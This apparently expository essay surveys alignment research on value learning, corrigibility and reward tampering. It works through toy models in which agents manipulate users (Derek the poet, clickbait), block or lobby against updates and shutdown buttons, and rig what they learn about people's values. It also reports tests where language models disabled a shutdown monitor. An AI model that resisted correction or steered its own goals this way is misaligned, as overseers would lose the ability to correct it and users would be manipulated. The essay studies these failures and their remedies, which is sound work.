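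The AI rates every step by Derek's present values, so its best policy is to turn him into a poet and keep encouraging him for as long as it runs. The later Derek, who has to live this way, rates each step at −10, for a total of −100 after ten steps and −1,000 after a hundred, but the AI's calculation leaves his ratings out. Under the real-time objective, which counts them, the AI's best policy is to leave Derek alone.

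If the life of a poet made Derek a hundred times more miserable, at −1,000 a step instead of −10, the AI would have exactly the same reason to encourage him, because only ambitious Derek's ratings count. So there is no limit to how unhappy the objective can leave people by their own later standards.

The AI's behavior here is partly defensible. Derek wanted to be a poet even if it made him unhappy, and people often stick with medical training or a difficult book through long stretches when they hate it. A good friend might push him to write for a year. But the friend would presumably stop once Derek hated poetry and no longer had the ambition, whereas the initial-reward objective never gives the AI a reason to stop.

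The same thing happens with clickbait. Under the real-time objective, a recommender that plans ahead avoids clickbait. Under the initial-reward objective, all recommendations are rated by the user's values on the first day, when they are still trusting and favour clickbait. Their later disillusionment is never counted, so the recommender keeps serving it.

### What the remedy gets right

Carroll and colleagues agree with Hibbard that judging the future by people's present values removes the direct incentive to manipulate them, since the AI gains nothing by changing how they rate the future. But people's behaviour is part of the future being judged, and it depends on what they want. If present values favour a future in which people behave in a certain way, the AI may do best by changing what people want so that they behave that way.

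Carroll and colleagues show this with another example, which they admit is implausible. A man wants to drink two units of water a day but always drinks one unit less than he aims for, so he drinks one and rates this shortfall at −1. The AI can frighten him about dehydration until he aims for three, and then he drinks two. This scores a perfect 0 by his original standard, but he now rates it at −5 because he is still short of his new goal and is anxious as well. An AI that judges the result by his original standard therefore has a reason to change what he wants.

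Some researchers have proposed designs that remove only the direct incentive, assuming that accidental changes are usually more innocent than changes a system gains from. That seems likely for small accidents. The assumption is less reassuring for an agent that is optimising hard, because the changes in Derek and the water drinker follow predictably from the best plan. These designs still prevent the crudest failure, in which the agent makes people easier to please and collects the higher ratings.

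### The prejudices of past centuries

Hibbard himself raises a broader objection to fixing the date permanently. He asks whether we would want our current world run according to the prejudices of past centuries. He argues that people will keep changing because they want to be richer, more intelligent and better educated, and that their values will change with them. They would see it as a catastrophe if AI systems ran the world to serve their old values.

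In 2012, Hibbard leaned towards periodic updates but noted that letting the utility function evolve could be risky. By 2015 he had decided that a function badly mismatched with humanity's values was the bigger risk, and that the agent must redefine its utility function periodically. At each update, perhaps at every time step, the agent relearns its model of the world and then takes its ratings from people as they are at that time. The update is part of the agent's definition, so the agent doesn't evaluate it as it does its other actions. Whether the agent would accept these updates is a separate problem.

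Regular updates would help Derek, because at the next one the AI would learn that he now dislikes being a poet and would stop encouraging him. They would not help Bob if he had already become a conspiracy theorist. As Carroll and colleagues point out, someone in his position may tell the AI again that he wants things to stay as they are. After each update, the AI would also judge the future by the values people hold at that point, including any that changed as a by-product of its own plans.

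### One fixed goal or a series of them

Even if people's values never changed, a fixed goal could still go wrong by leaving something out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and gives a robot a proxy, a simplified goal that includes only some of them. The person always prefers more of each attribute, but the world can hold only so much of all of them at once.

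Their example is a content recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity, and community well-being. The person's utility is the sum of the four, whose squares can't add up to more than 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are harder and more costly, and well-being is the hardest. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. Suppose the system starts out strong on diversity and well-being.

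| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| end | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises throughout, while true utility first rises to its highest possible value and then falls below where it began. A designer who checked midway would have found the proxy working very well.

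The paper's main theorem covers any proxy that leaves out at least one attribute, provided that the proxy is continuous and rises with every attribute it includes. The theorem assumes that, for every level of utility, the possible states of the world that reach that level form a closed and bounded (compact) set. Roughly, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Then, for any level of utility, however low, a robot that pursues the proxy to its limit will bring the person down to that level or below it if at least one attribute missing from the proxy can fall far enough. In the recommender example, the damage stops at 14.1 because the proxy cannot rise any further once diversity and well-being reach zero.

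Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give a simpler set of assumptions that guarantees compactness. The main one is that as an attribute increases, each further increase adds less value relative to the room it takes up. This assumption is plausible for many things people care about. It is harder to say whether the missing attributes can fall without limit, and a real optimiser may not be able to pursue its proxy to the end.

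They then let the person step in at regular intervals to keep the proxy, replace it or switch the robot off. This isn't enough by itself, because a badly behaved robot could destroy a vast amount of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue between two checks. In the worst case, the person can do no better than switch it off immediately. They therefore assume an efficient robot, which gives up diversity or well-being only to gain more of something the proxy measures.

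With an efficient robot, the person should choose the attributes that currently add the most utility per unit of limited resources. At the start of the example, this ratio is 0.25 for revenue and engagement and about 0.08 for diversity and well-being, so the designers picked the right pair. At the midway point it is 0.10 for all four, and the person should stop. If utility has diminishing returns and resource use meets suitable conditions, every gain on a well-chosen proxy is also a gain in utility within some distance of the current state. The robot must not move the state beyond that distance between checks, and it must not interfere with the person's ability to change the proxy.

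Instead of revising the proxy, a designer could tell the robot to leave the attributes missing from it as they are. With diversity and well-being held at 6, the recommender can raise revenue and engagement only to about 3.7 each, for a true utility of about 19.5. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell warn that leaving the missing attributes unchanged is difficult when they are numerous and unknown. Revising the proxy requires the person to recognise what matters most at every check. That is easier than writing down a complete list of values, but for a recommender the person must judge each time how much community well-being matters, and well-being is hard to measure.

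In this model, the person's true utility never changes. The theorem is therefore a good argument for revising an incomplete description of what people want, but it doesn't establish what to do when their wants change.

### Three reasons to revise

An update to a learned value model may correct errors in the model, reflect people's new beliefs about how to get what they want, or reflect changes in what they ultimately want. An update often does all three at once, but each needs a different justification.

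**Correcting the model** is the easiest to defend. De Font-Reaulx (2025) points out in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* that people never show how they feel about most of what could happen to them. For example, he values not having a scorpion in his bedroom but has never had to run away from one. The more outcomes a machine can bring about, the more of these unobserved values it has to predict, and some predictions will be wrong.

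Errors in a model of human values can be corrected by learning a new model later, without adopting people's later values. For example, a model learned in 2035 could describe more accurately what people wanted in 2030. Hibbard's equations don't provide for this, because they require the values to be dated no earlier than the model. Any relearning therefore also brings in people's newer values, whether or not the designers want them.

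**New beliefs about means** can change what people ask for while their ends stay the same. De Font-Reaulx's example is Miriam, who values a flu vaccination because she values not having the flu. He writes the value of an outcome *o* as

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ)

where r(o) is the value of the outcome for its own sake, and each impact is the difference that *o* makes, according to the person's beliefs, to the expected value of some other outcome xᵢ. Suppose that Miriam rates having the flu at −10 and not having it at 0, and believes that the vaccine cuts her risk from 25 per cent to 5 per cent. Vaccination is then worth 2 to her. If she reads that this year's vaccine is a poor match and only cuts the risk to 20 per cent, it is worth 0.5. She dislikes the flu exactly as much as before.

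A plain utility function would contain the 2 but not the reason for it, so the machine would have to relearn Miriam's values after every piece of medical news. De Font-Reaulx proposes models that represent which values depend on which others, so that a machine could work out the 0.5 from her new belief. He reports no tests of this proposal. The chain of reasons may also be hard to learn, since participants in the photograph and jam experiments readily explained choices they had not made.

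Miriam's new belief is presumably true, but De Font-Reaulx leaves open what a machine should do for someone who values smoking only because he wrongly believes that it hardly affects his health. An objective that holds the person's whole cognitive state fixed also holds his false beliefs fixed. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a designer could instead use the ratings people would give if their beliefs were correct, but note that this is itself a moral choice.

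Hibbard's design avoids part of the problem because the agent predicts the results of each action and the modelled people only rate them. The smoker would see his lungs in 2050 instead of having to guess their condition, but he would still have to notice the damage in a display that covers only a short stretch of time.

**New ends** are the difficult case. In de Font-Reaulx's formula they are changes in r(o), the value that something has for its own sake, and correct information about vaccines or lungs can't settle whether a machine should follow them. The prejudices of past centuries came partly from false beliefs and partly from people's ends. A father in 1800 might have opposed educating girls because he thought study would ruin their health, and better information could have changed his mind. Another father might have opposed it because he wanted women to stay subordinate to men. A machine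 that corrected only false beliefs would have kept serving the second father's wishes. To drop them, it would have had to adopt later generations' new ends, and it would then need some way to distinguish that change from Bob's conversion. That problem belongs to theories of how a person's different selves should count.

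## Will an agent accept changes to its own utility function?

All three reasons for revising a learned value model assume that the agent will allow the revision, but it has some reason not to. Once its utility function changes, its later actions will serve the new function, which is usually worse by the standard of the old one. If the agent is free to choose whether to update, it can compare the update with its other options and reject it. An update written into the agent's definition, like Hibbard's periodic relearning, happens without that comparison.

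### An ideal agent leaves itself alone

Hibbard first considers an agent that can rewrite itself at will. At each step it picks an action and also a policy to choose its next action, which can be the policy it already has or any other. Its value calculation is:

v(π, h) = u(h) + γ · v(π′, ha′), where π(h) = ⟨a′, π′⟩

v(π, ha) = Σₒ ρ(o | ha) · v(π, hao)

Here π is the policy in use, a′ is the action it picks after history *h*, and π′ is the policy it hands over to. The ideal agent, π\*, always picks the pair of action and successor with the highest value. The same *u* appears throughout, so the agent would choose a successor with a different goal only if that successor served the present goal better than the present agent does.

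Hibbard's Proposition 8.1 is that π\* never replaces itself. The proposition assumes that the environment has access to the agent only through the agent's actions and observations, that the agent has enough computing power to do the whole calculation, and that it changes its policy only when the new one is strictly better.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that after some history a rival policy has a strictly higher value than π\* can reach with any action. That value is an average over the possible next observations, so the rival must have a higher value than π\* after at least one of them. The present utility at that point is the same for both policies, so subtracting it and dividing by γ shows that the difference must come from the pair of action and successor that the rival picks there. But π\* picks the best pair by definition, so the rival's value can't be higher.

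The proposition covers the utility function and the discount factor, but not the model of the world. An agent can't use its present model to find out that another would predict better, because all its forecasts come from the present one. It has to look at its history instead, so Hibbard doesn't leave relearning to the agent's choice.

Real machines don't meet the premises. Others can inspect or damage their hardware, and their computing power is limited. Such an agent has good reasons to modify itself, for example by adding processors. But it would do so to pursue its present goal more effectively, and that doesn't make it any more willing to accept a new one.

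### Updates the agent did not choose

In 2012 Hibbard noted that proofs of this kind don't rule out his periodic updates, because the proofs assume that the agent uses its current utility function to evaluate every change to that function. However, the agent still uses its current function to evaluate all its other actions, and some of those could stop the updates.

Suppose an agent expects a value of 10 if it keeps its present goal and 4 if an update replaces that goal. Both values are measured by the present goal, and the second is lower because the updated agent would spend its time on something else. If blocking the update reduces the value by 1, blocking yields 9 and allowing the update yields 4, so the agent blocks it. It would do so for any reduction smaller than 6. It would also try an unreliable method that reduced the value by 1, as long as the method had more than a one-in-six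 chance of success. The agent doesn't consider how well things would go as measured by the new goal, even if the designers sent the update because the old goal was a mistake.

Hibbard calls this an inconsistency between the agent's utility function and its definition. He connects it with "motivated value selection", a term from Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015) for cases where an agent's current values partly determine its future ones because the agent manipulates its surroundings. Hibbard prefers his own term because it covers more than values. For example, an agent that maximises utility within constraints has a reason to remove the constraints. Armstrong's term also covers an agent that lets the updates run but steers the evidence they use, which is a separate problem.

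### Learning inside a function that never changes

One way to avoid the conflict is to make learning about values part of a fixed utility function. Dewey proposed in 2011 that an agent hold a pool of candidate functions and weight each by its probability given the history so far:

u′(h) = Σ P(u | h) · u(h)

Hibbard points out that this sum is a single utility function. New evidence changes the weights, but the rule for changing them was there from the start, so the agent has no change of goal to resist.

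This is easy to get wrong, as Armstrong shows with an example from an Eddie Izzard sketch. An agent thinks baking cakes and killing people are equally likely to be what is right. It can bake one cake or kill three people, and it can ask first which view is correct. Suppose it judges its later actions by its current even weights. If it asks, half the time it will bake one cake, worth 0.5, and half the time it will kill three people, worth 1.5, for an average of 1. It therefore chooses not to ask, because it will then kill three people for a value of 1.5.

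The agent errs by using its current weights to judge the choices of its better-informed future self. If it instead scores each outcome with the weights it would have after hearing the answer, asking scores 2 and not asking still scores 1.5, so it asks. The agent can still go wrong when it can predict the answer, but that is again a problem of steering the evidence.

Even a correct version has a part that designers can't repair. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) introduced that word for an agent that tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to correct it. The paper describes an agent that is uncertain about its exact utility function but has instructions to maximise everyone's internal satisfaction. The programmers assume that if it does something alarming, they can tell it they are dissatisfied. The agent would investigate whether opiates or stimulants satisfy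 people more, and it would resist being switched off before it had finished drugging them. It is open to evidence about which drug works better, but the programmers object to the rule it uses to interpret that evidence. An agent with a learned value model could likewise accept any amount of new data about people and still resist a repair to how it infers values from data.

### Waiting for a good model

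Hibbard's two-stage design can reduce the conflict, because the designers can give the learning agent more history and computing power before the acting agent starts. The better the first model is, the less each later update changes. If the update in the small case lowered the value from 10 to 9.5 instead of to 4, the agent would lose more by blocking it (1) than by accepting it (0.5).

So the agent permits small updates and resists large ones, and how large an update it permits depends on how easily it can block it. Waiting also can't account for future changes in people. Hibbard doesn't expect the utility function ever to settle, partly because humanity keeps changing. The model might converge on the truth in theory, but he notes that the universe has far more possible states than there are Planck times (extremely short units of time) in a trillion years. He later preferred an agent that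 learns the updating procedure itself, with an added rule against changing people's values.

### Judging by the current reward function

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) examines agents whose reward function can change while they run. In its example, an agent on a grid pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Two settings, each +1 or −1, fix the reward for a rock and for a diamond. The user wants diamonds, but the initial settings reward rocks. The user corrects the settings if the agent crosses the user's square, and the agent flips them if it steps on the squares that hold them.

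A standard agent maximises the reward it will actually receive, so it sets both to +1 and collects everything. It seeks to change its own reward function because its future rewards will come from whatever function it has by then.

Everitt and colleagues trace one remedy to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who in 2007 had agents judge the future by the reward function they have now. At step *k* the agent stops maximising the first of these sums and maximises the second:

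Σ R(Sₜ; Θₜ)

Σ R(Sₜ; Θₖ)

Here Sₜ is the state at time *t*, Θₜ the settings at that time, and Θₖ the current settings. As in Hibbard's proposal to have today's people rate the future, the agent no longer gains by making its reward function easier to satisfy. Whether it accepts a correction depends on how it predicts its own later behaviour.

One version of the agent predicts, when planning, that meeting the user would lead it to collect diamonds, which its current settings penalise. It therefore avoids the user, leaves the settings alone and collects rocks. In the small case, it compares 4 with 9 and blocks the update. Everitt and colleagues show that, under three assumptions, the only reason such an agent can have to influence its reward function is to preserve it.

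The other version plans as if it would follow its present goal at every later step, although it won't. In the small case it expects 10 if it allows the update, because it doesn't count the loss, and 9 if it blocks the update, so it allows it. In the grid it has no reason to avoid the user or touch the settings, and it gathers diamonds as intended.

This agent permits updates only because its plans are based on a false assumption about its own future. As a result, it may push rocks into the goal area for several steps and then have to clear them out again. It also has no reason to protect its reward function from accidents. Everitt and colleagues leave the choice between the two versions to the designer, who has to decide whether protection from accidents matters more than the user's ability to make changes.

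A designer could also make that choice without noticing. Q-learning, a common training algorithm, values each action as if the agent will take the best available actions afterward. SARSA, a close relative, uses the actions the agent actually takes next. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that Q-learning may naturally ignore later changes and that some variants of SARSA may plan for them.

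The assumptions behind these results can also fail. One is that the reward function has no direct effect on the world. If other parties can read it, the agent might adopt a friendlier one to convince them that it will cooperate. Another, which matters only for the agent that plans ahead, is that the reward function carries no information about what will happen next. If that assumption fails, the agent may tamper with the reward function just to learn from the user's reaction.

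### Compensating the agent for the change

Soares and colleagues argue that an agent penalised for blocking updates would look for ways of blocking them that the penalty doesn't cover. They compare the penalty to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns the bread. They would rather remove the agent's incentive to block updates, and they study the problem in its simplest form, a button that shuts the agent down.

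The agent has a normal utility function, U_N, and a second one, U_S, that rewards shutting down. Soares and colleagues look for a way of combining the two that meets five requirements:

- The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
- It has no incentive to prevent the press.
- It has no incentive to cause the press.
- It builds other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too.
- Otherwise it maximises U_N.

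The obvious combination uses U_N until the programmers press the button, then gives the agent a fixed utility for shutting down. Soares and colleagues prove that if this utility is too low, the agent has a reason to prevent the press, and if it is too high, the agent has a reason to cause it. Suppose normal work is worth 10 and the programmers have a 50 per cent chance of pressing the button. The agent can cut that chance to 10 per cent or raise it to 90 per cent, but either action reduces the value of its normal work by 1.

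| Payoff for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Discourage a press | Encourage a press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7.0 | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 16 | 13.0 | 9.7 | 15.3 |

If the payoff is 16 and the agent can't reach the button, it might deliberately cause harm to get the programmers to press it. In this example, any payoff between 7.75 and 10.25 gives the agent no incentive to interfere with the button, but the range shrinks as the agent loses less utility by interfering. A payoff of 10, the most the agent could get if nobody pressed the button, always works.

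The designers would have to know that number in advance. Armstrong's technique, utility indifference, has the agent compute it. Suppose that an update replaces one function, U_X, with another, U_Y. The LessWrong article *utility indifference* gives the compensation the agent receives as:

θ = max E[U_X] − max E[U_Y]

Each term is the highest expected utility the agent could reach under that function. If the agent could expect 10 under the old function and 7 under the new one, θ is 3 and the total is 10 whether or not the update happens. Giving up 1 unit of utility to block or hasten the update would lower the total to 9. Armstrong describes an agent that purely maximises the old function before the transition and the new one afterwards, provided that its programmers told it to accept the update. The agent neither resists the update nor seeks it.

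But the agent has no reason to protect the update either. It expects the same total with or without the update, so it gains nothing by maintaining the equipment that delivers it. If the cable to the button corrodes, an indifferent agent can leave it that way, whereas Soares and colleagues want a corrigible agent to repair it or at least tell someone. Arbital's *Utility indifference* also lists, as one of the technique's aims, that the AI should want to keep the switch in existence even if it can modify itself.

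The compensation term can reward an agent for making its prospects under the new function look poor. The worse they look, the larger the compensation, so an agent that could make them look poor when θ is calculated, and then do better, would gain. The LessWrong article treats the minus sign in front of U_Y as a warning, and credits Eliezer Yudkowsky and Benja Fallenstein, who co-wrote *Corrigibility*, with an argument against this version. In 2015, Soares and colleagues knew of no design that met all five requirements.

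### Holtman's car factory

Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, claims to meet them all with a safety layer, which he first described in 2019, that can be added to any utility-maximising agent. He illustrates the problem with a simulated agent that runs a car factory for 25 time steps. In each step it can build ten petrol cars or ten electric ones. A petrol car earns a reward of 2 until people press a button to stop petrol production, and −2 after that. An electric car always earns 1. If the agent doesn't influence them, people press the button at the end of the sixth step.

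The agent can also build nine petrol cars and use the spare capacity to lobby for an earlier or later press. Lobbying means building one fewer car, a loss of 2, while each extra step before the press earns 20 instead of 10. An agent with no lobbying power builds petrol cars for six steps and then switches to electric ones, as it should. An agent with any lobbying power lobbies for delay. If one act of lobbying can postpone the press by a step and a half or more, the press never happens.

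Holtman then varies the reward for an electric car after the press, with each act of lobbying moving the press by 0.6 of a step.

| Reward per electric car after the press | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | builds petrol cars for one step, then lobbies for delay |
| 1.5 | builds petrol cars for three steps, then lobbies for delay |
| 2.0 | doesn't lobby |
| 2.5 | builds petrol cars for three steps, then lobbies for an earlier press |
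| 3.0 | lobbies for an earlier press from the start |

The balance point is exactly 2 because a car is then worth the same before and after the button is pressed. The designers would have to build that figure in before the agent starts. If people chose it when they pressed the button, the agent could lobby them over the figure instead. Holtman's layer therefore follows Armstrong in having the agent calculate the correction itself when the button is pressed.

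Holtman proves that the layer works in a large class of worlds. He also finds that the agent not only permits the update but has an incentive to protect the layer's key parts, which plain indifference doesn't provide. The proof excludes hostile worlds, where an outside force may be strong enough to break the layer. The simulated agent plans with a perfect copy of its toy world's physics and has nothing to learn, so the runs show which behaviour scores best under the objective, but not whether a trained system would discover it.

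In a later paper, Holtman describes an agent that provably meets all five requirements and is still less corrigible than one would like. The requirements may therefore be too weak a test of corrigibility.

### Letting the agent refuse for free

The most recent proposal, *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025), begins by giving the agent a way to refuse any update without giving anything up. Such an agent has no reason to use resources on disabling buttons or lobbying.

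The agent then gets a new goal with a discount factor of zero, so that only the reward for its current choice counts. It receives this reward after choosing an action but before carrying it out. The reward is a forecast of how well the original goal would do in the long run if the agent took that action and refused all updates, whether or not it really refuses them. Accepting updates adds a small bonus, δ. In the small case, where blocking costs 1, the scores are:

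| Action | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| carry on and refuse the update | 10 | 10 |
| carry on and accept it | 4 | 10 + δ |
| block it, set to refuse | 9 | 9 |
| block it, set to accept | 9 | 9 + δ |

An agent with the original goal has reason to refuse an update, while one with the transformed goal has reason to keep doing the same work and accept the update. Hudson proves that the transformation does not reduce performance before anyone requests an update, and that no other corrigible goal would serve the original one better. The proofs assume that the original goal assigns no value to the agent's having that goal. The performance results also assume that an action has the same effects whichever goal motivates it.

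Hudson tested the idea in a grid with two shutdown signals, one from an authorised channel and one from an unauthorised channel, each with a button that disables it. The agent was supposed to disable only the unauthorised signal. Agents with the transformed goal usually did this, while agents given standard training, extra rewards for updates or a hard-coded rule to accept updates almost never did. In a second grid, where an update changed which fruit the agent picked, a large reward for updates worked about as well as the transformation. Language models have begun to resist correction in tests, so Hudson also put the transformed goal into the prompts of three of them. The rate at which they disabled a monitor that could shut them down fell from 73 per cent to 1 per cent.

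Hudson also objects that an earlier technique by Orseau and Armstrong, which Everitt and colleagues adapted for their change-ignoring agent, requires a model of the world that leaves out the agent and the shutdown signals. Hudson makes a similar objection to a later paper by Holtman, but it is less clear that this applies to the car-factory design, since Holtman's model explicitly places the agent, its actuators and the people around it inside the world.

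These results weaken the 2015 conclusion that the problem was wide open, at least for idealised agents. Hudson's basic transformation meets four of the five requirements. An extension meets the remaining requirement, which concerns building new agents, but it needs a list of the actions that create agents unwilling to accept updates, and nobody has a complete list.

The transformed agent permits updates and slightly prefers to accept them, but it doesn't seek them out, because the bonus is the same whether or not anyone sends one. It doesn't protect the channel they arrive through, either. If blocking updates didn't lower the agent's utility, blocking and carrying on would tie at 10 + δ, so Hudson advises designers to make interference reduce utility at least slightly. An action that helps the original goal and happens to cut off updates would score higher still. For instance, a machine told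 to save electricity might switch off the receiver for its updates.

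## Can the agent be kept from steering what it learns about people's values?

An agent that accepts every update can still affect what the updates contain. Suppose a city's AI learns what residents want from a yearly survey. It could spend the year persuading them to care less about their health, or it could send the survey only to residents who already care little about it. The persuasion changes what people value, while the choice of recipients changes only what the agent believes they value. Either way, the agent ends up with a goal that is easier to satisfy. Armstrong's term "motivated value selection" covers both.

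### Dewey's value learner

Dewey's value learner scores a history h by averaging the candidate utility functions u, weighting each by its probability given h: u′(h) = Σ P(u | h) · u(h). This rule is fixed, so the agent has no change of goal to resist. Hibbard adds that unless P(u | h) contains some specific mechanism, designers may as well use u′ directly and drop the candidates.

An agent with a fixed function can still steer what it learns, because the history *h* appears in the formula twice, as the outcome to judge and as the evidence for how to judge it. If the city's AI sends out a biased survey, the answers become part of *h* and shift weight towards a function that is easier to satisfy. The AI has then chosen its own goal while following its learning rule exactly.

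The LessWrong article *value learners and wireheading* explains that Dewey's agent can't wirehead in the traditional sense, by tampering with its own reward, because its utility function changes through an abstract calculation rather than a physical process. Hibbard makes a similar argument about model-based utility functions, but Everitt and Hutter (2016) point out in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* that it doesn't cover an agent that shifts the evidence towards utility functions that are easier to satisfy.

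### Asking a parent for career advice

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines the problem exactly for agents that learn a reward function while pursuing it, which makes people's feedback something to optimise. In one of its examples, an algorithm earns reward when a user enters a correct password, so it has a reason to tell the user the password while nominally asking for it.

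The main example is a child who can't decide between banking and medicine, asks either the mother or the father, and adopts whichever career that parent names. Banking is the easier goal. Whichever parent the child asks, the reward function for banking, R_B, gives 10 and the one for medicine, R_D, gives 1.

A learning process is a rule, P(R | h), that gives the probability of each reward function R given a complete history h. Here the rule is to believe the parent who answered. Whether the child can exploit this rule depends on what the child expects the parents to say.

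| What the child expects | Result of asking the mother | Result of asking the father | Type of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| the parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | R_B or R_D, evenly | R_B or R_D, evenly | uninfluenceable |
| all four pairs of answers are equally likely | R_B or R_D, evenly | R_B or R_D, evenly | unriggable but influenceable |
| the mother will say banker and the father doctor | R_B | R_D | riggable |

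Learning is **unriggable** if the agent's policy makes no difference to the average reward function it expects to end up with. Formally, the following sum must be the same for every policy π, from every point hₘ in the history:

Σ P(h | hₘ, π) · e(h), where e(h) = Σ P(R | h) · R

The first sum runs over the complete histories that could follow hₘ, and e(h) is the average of the candidate reward functions, weighted by their probabilities after *h*. Otherwise the learning is **riggable**. A child who already knows that the mother will say banker and the father will say doctor learns nothing by asking. The child determines the career by choosing which parent to ask, and will ask the mother to get the reward of 10.

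Learning is **uninfluenceable** if some fact about the world settles the right reward function and the agent's actions can only help to reveal it. In that case there is a probability P(R | μ) for each possible environment μ, and the agent's beliefs about the reward follow from its beliefs about the environment:

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h)

This condition holds when the parents always agree, because the fact in question is the answer that both would give. It fails when all four pairs of answers are possible. In one of the possible worlds, the mother would say banker and the father doctor. A child who asks the mother becomes certain of R_B without ruling out this world, so R_B must be right in it. But a child who asks the father becomes certain of R_D, so by the same reasoning R_D must be right in it too, and no single fact about the world can make both right.

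All uninfluenceable learning is unriggable, but unriggable learning can still go badly wrong. Armstrong and colleagues describe an agent that is about to play chess. A coin flip will decide its colour, and it normally gets a reward if its side wins. Before the flip, it can choose to be rewarded if its opponent wins instead. The chance that it will be rewarded for a White win is one half either way, so the learning is unriggable. The agent still reverses its reward, because losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning.

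Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. If the set of possible environments is large enough, then for any unriggable process one can construct an uninfluenceable one with the same average reward function after every history, and therefore the same best behaviour. But the construction can assign very strange reward functions to particular worlds. When all four pairs of answers are possible, a world where both parents say banker gets the reward function 1.5·R_B − 0.5·R_D, which doesn't match either parent's advice. The theorem is therefore weak support for accepting a learning process that is unriggable but not uninfluenceable.

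### Accepting a loss to get an easier goal

An agent with riggable learning may even accept an outcome that is worse under every reward function it is considering. Suppose again that the mother will say banker and the father doctor, but that asking the mother reduces the agent's reward by 1 under both reward functions.

| Action | Reward under R_B | Reward under R_D | Function learned | Reward received |
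|---|---|---|---|---|
| ask the mother | 9 | 0 | R_B | 9 |
| ask the father | 10 | 1 | R_D | 1 |

Asking the father is better by 1 whichever career is right. The child asks the mother anyway, because it compares 9 under one function with 1 under the other.

Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with unriggable learning never accepts a guaranteed loss of this kind. Riggable learning doesn't always lead to such a loss. Without the extra penalty, for example, the child loses nothing by asking the mother. Armstrong and colleagues also prove that learning is riggable if and only if its reward functions can be relabeled so that the best policy accepts such a loss. An agent that accepts no such losses in testing may therefore still have riggable learning, because its particular rewards may not produce them.

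### What the envelope would have said

Armstrong and colleagues propose a fix that works for any learning process, and illustrate it with a reward function written in an envelope. An agent told to maximise the reward function that someone put in the envelope an hour ago can't change its goal, but an agent told to maximise whatever the envelope will contain in an hour can write its own. The fix is to tell the agent to maximise what the envelope would have contained in an hour if the designers had never switched the agent on. The agent can still put its own message inside, but that message isn't evidence of what would otherwise have been there.

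To apply this in general, designers choose a default policy π₀ and use the reward function that the original process would have produced under that policy:

P(R | μ) = Σ P(h | π₀, μ) · P(R | h)

The right-hand side depends only on the world and on a policy chosen in advance, so the agent's real actions can't affect it.

The test of this idea uses a small grid. The father stands one square west of the agent and the mother two squares east, with money to the north and a stethoscope to the south. Each step carries a penalty of 0.1. An agent that hasn't asked anyone gives the two careers equal weight. The default policy walks to the mother, so the counterfactual agent takes her answer as correct, and the last two columns below use her answer as the standard.

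| Expected answers | What the ordinary agent does | Its own estimate | Its reward by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mother banker, father doctor | visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| both doctor | asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| all four pairs equally likely | asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
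| parents agree, either answer equally likely | asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the ordinary agent already knows what the mother will say, but its learning rule doesn't count this knowledge until it has heard her, so it wastes four steps. The second case is more worrying because the agent avoids both parents, knowing that either would say doctor. It does so because half of a reward of 10 is more than a full reward of 1. Similarly, a company might never ask its customers about a profitable feature because it suspects they would object.

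These tests use a tiny world with a known list of possible answers, so they illustrate the definitions but don't show how often trained systems behave this way. The fix also depends heavily on the default policy. If the default had been to visit the father, his answer would have counted as correct, and the mathematics doesn't favour either parent. Armstrong and colleagues concede that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, it will almost certainly be riggable. Designers would have to settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and as a "parent", which is a serious drawback because they expect to revise a learned value model.

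Uninfluenceable learning has a further drawback when people's values can change. What residents will want in 2050 depends partly on what the agent does before then, so the agent can't adopt their 2050 values as its goal. It could use what they want today, or what they would have wanted without it, but either choice also excludes anything they come to value because the agent taught them well. Uninfluenceable learning only prevents the agent from influencing its goal, so the agent may still change people as a means to that goal, as the AI did with Derek the poet.

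### Assistance games

The counterfactual method takes away the agent's influence over its goal. A different approach gives the agent a reason to find out what people want. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a game between a human and a robot. Inverse reinforcement learning means working out a reward function from someone's behaviour, and researchers now usually call the cooperative version an assistance game. Both players receive the same reward at each step:

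R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

Here *s* is the state of the world, a_H and a_R are the two players' actions, and θ represents the human's preferences. Only the human knows θ, but both players know the initial probability of each possible θ, and each can see the other's actions. Sharing a reward gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, so the designers don't have to add either as a separate goal.

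Suppose a robot is cooking for Mina and thinks she is equally likely to prefer curry or soup. Her preferred dish is worth 6 to her if it is curry and 10 if it is soup, and the other dish is worth nothing. Without asking her, the robot does best by making soup, which has an expected value of 5. Asking subtracts 1 but raises the expected value to (6 + 10)/2 − 1 = 7, so the robot asks. It will get less reward if she prefers curry than if she prefers soup, but it has no reason to avoid finding out that she prefers curry, because serving her soup would then earn nothing.

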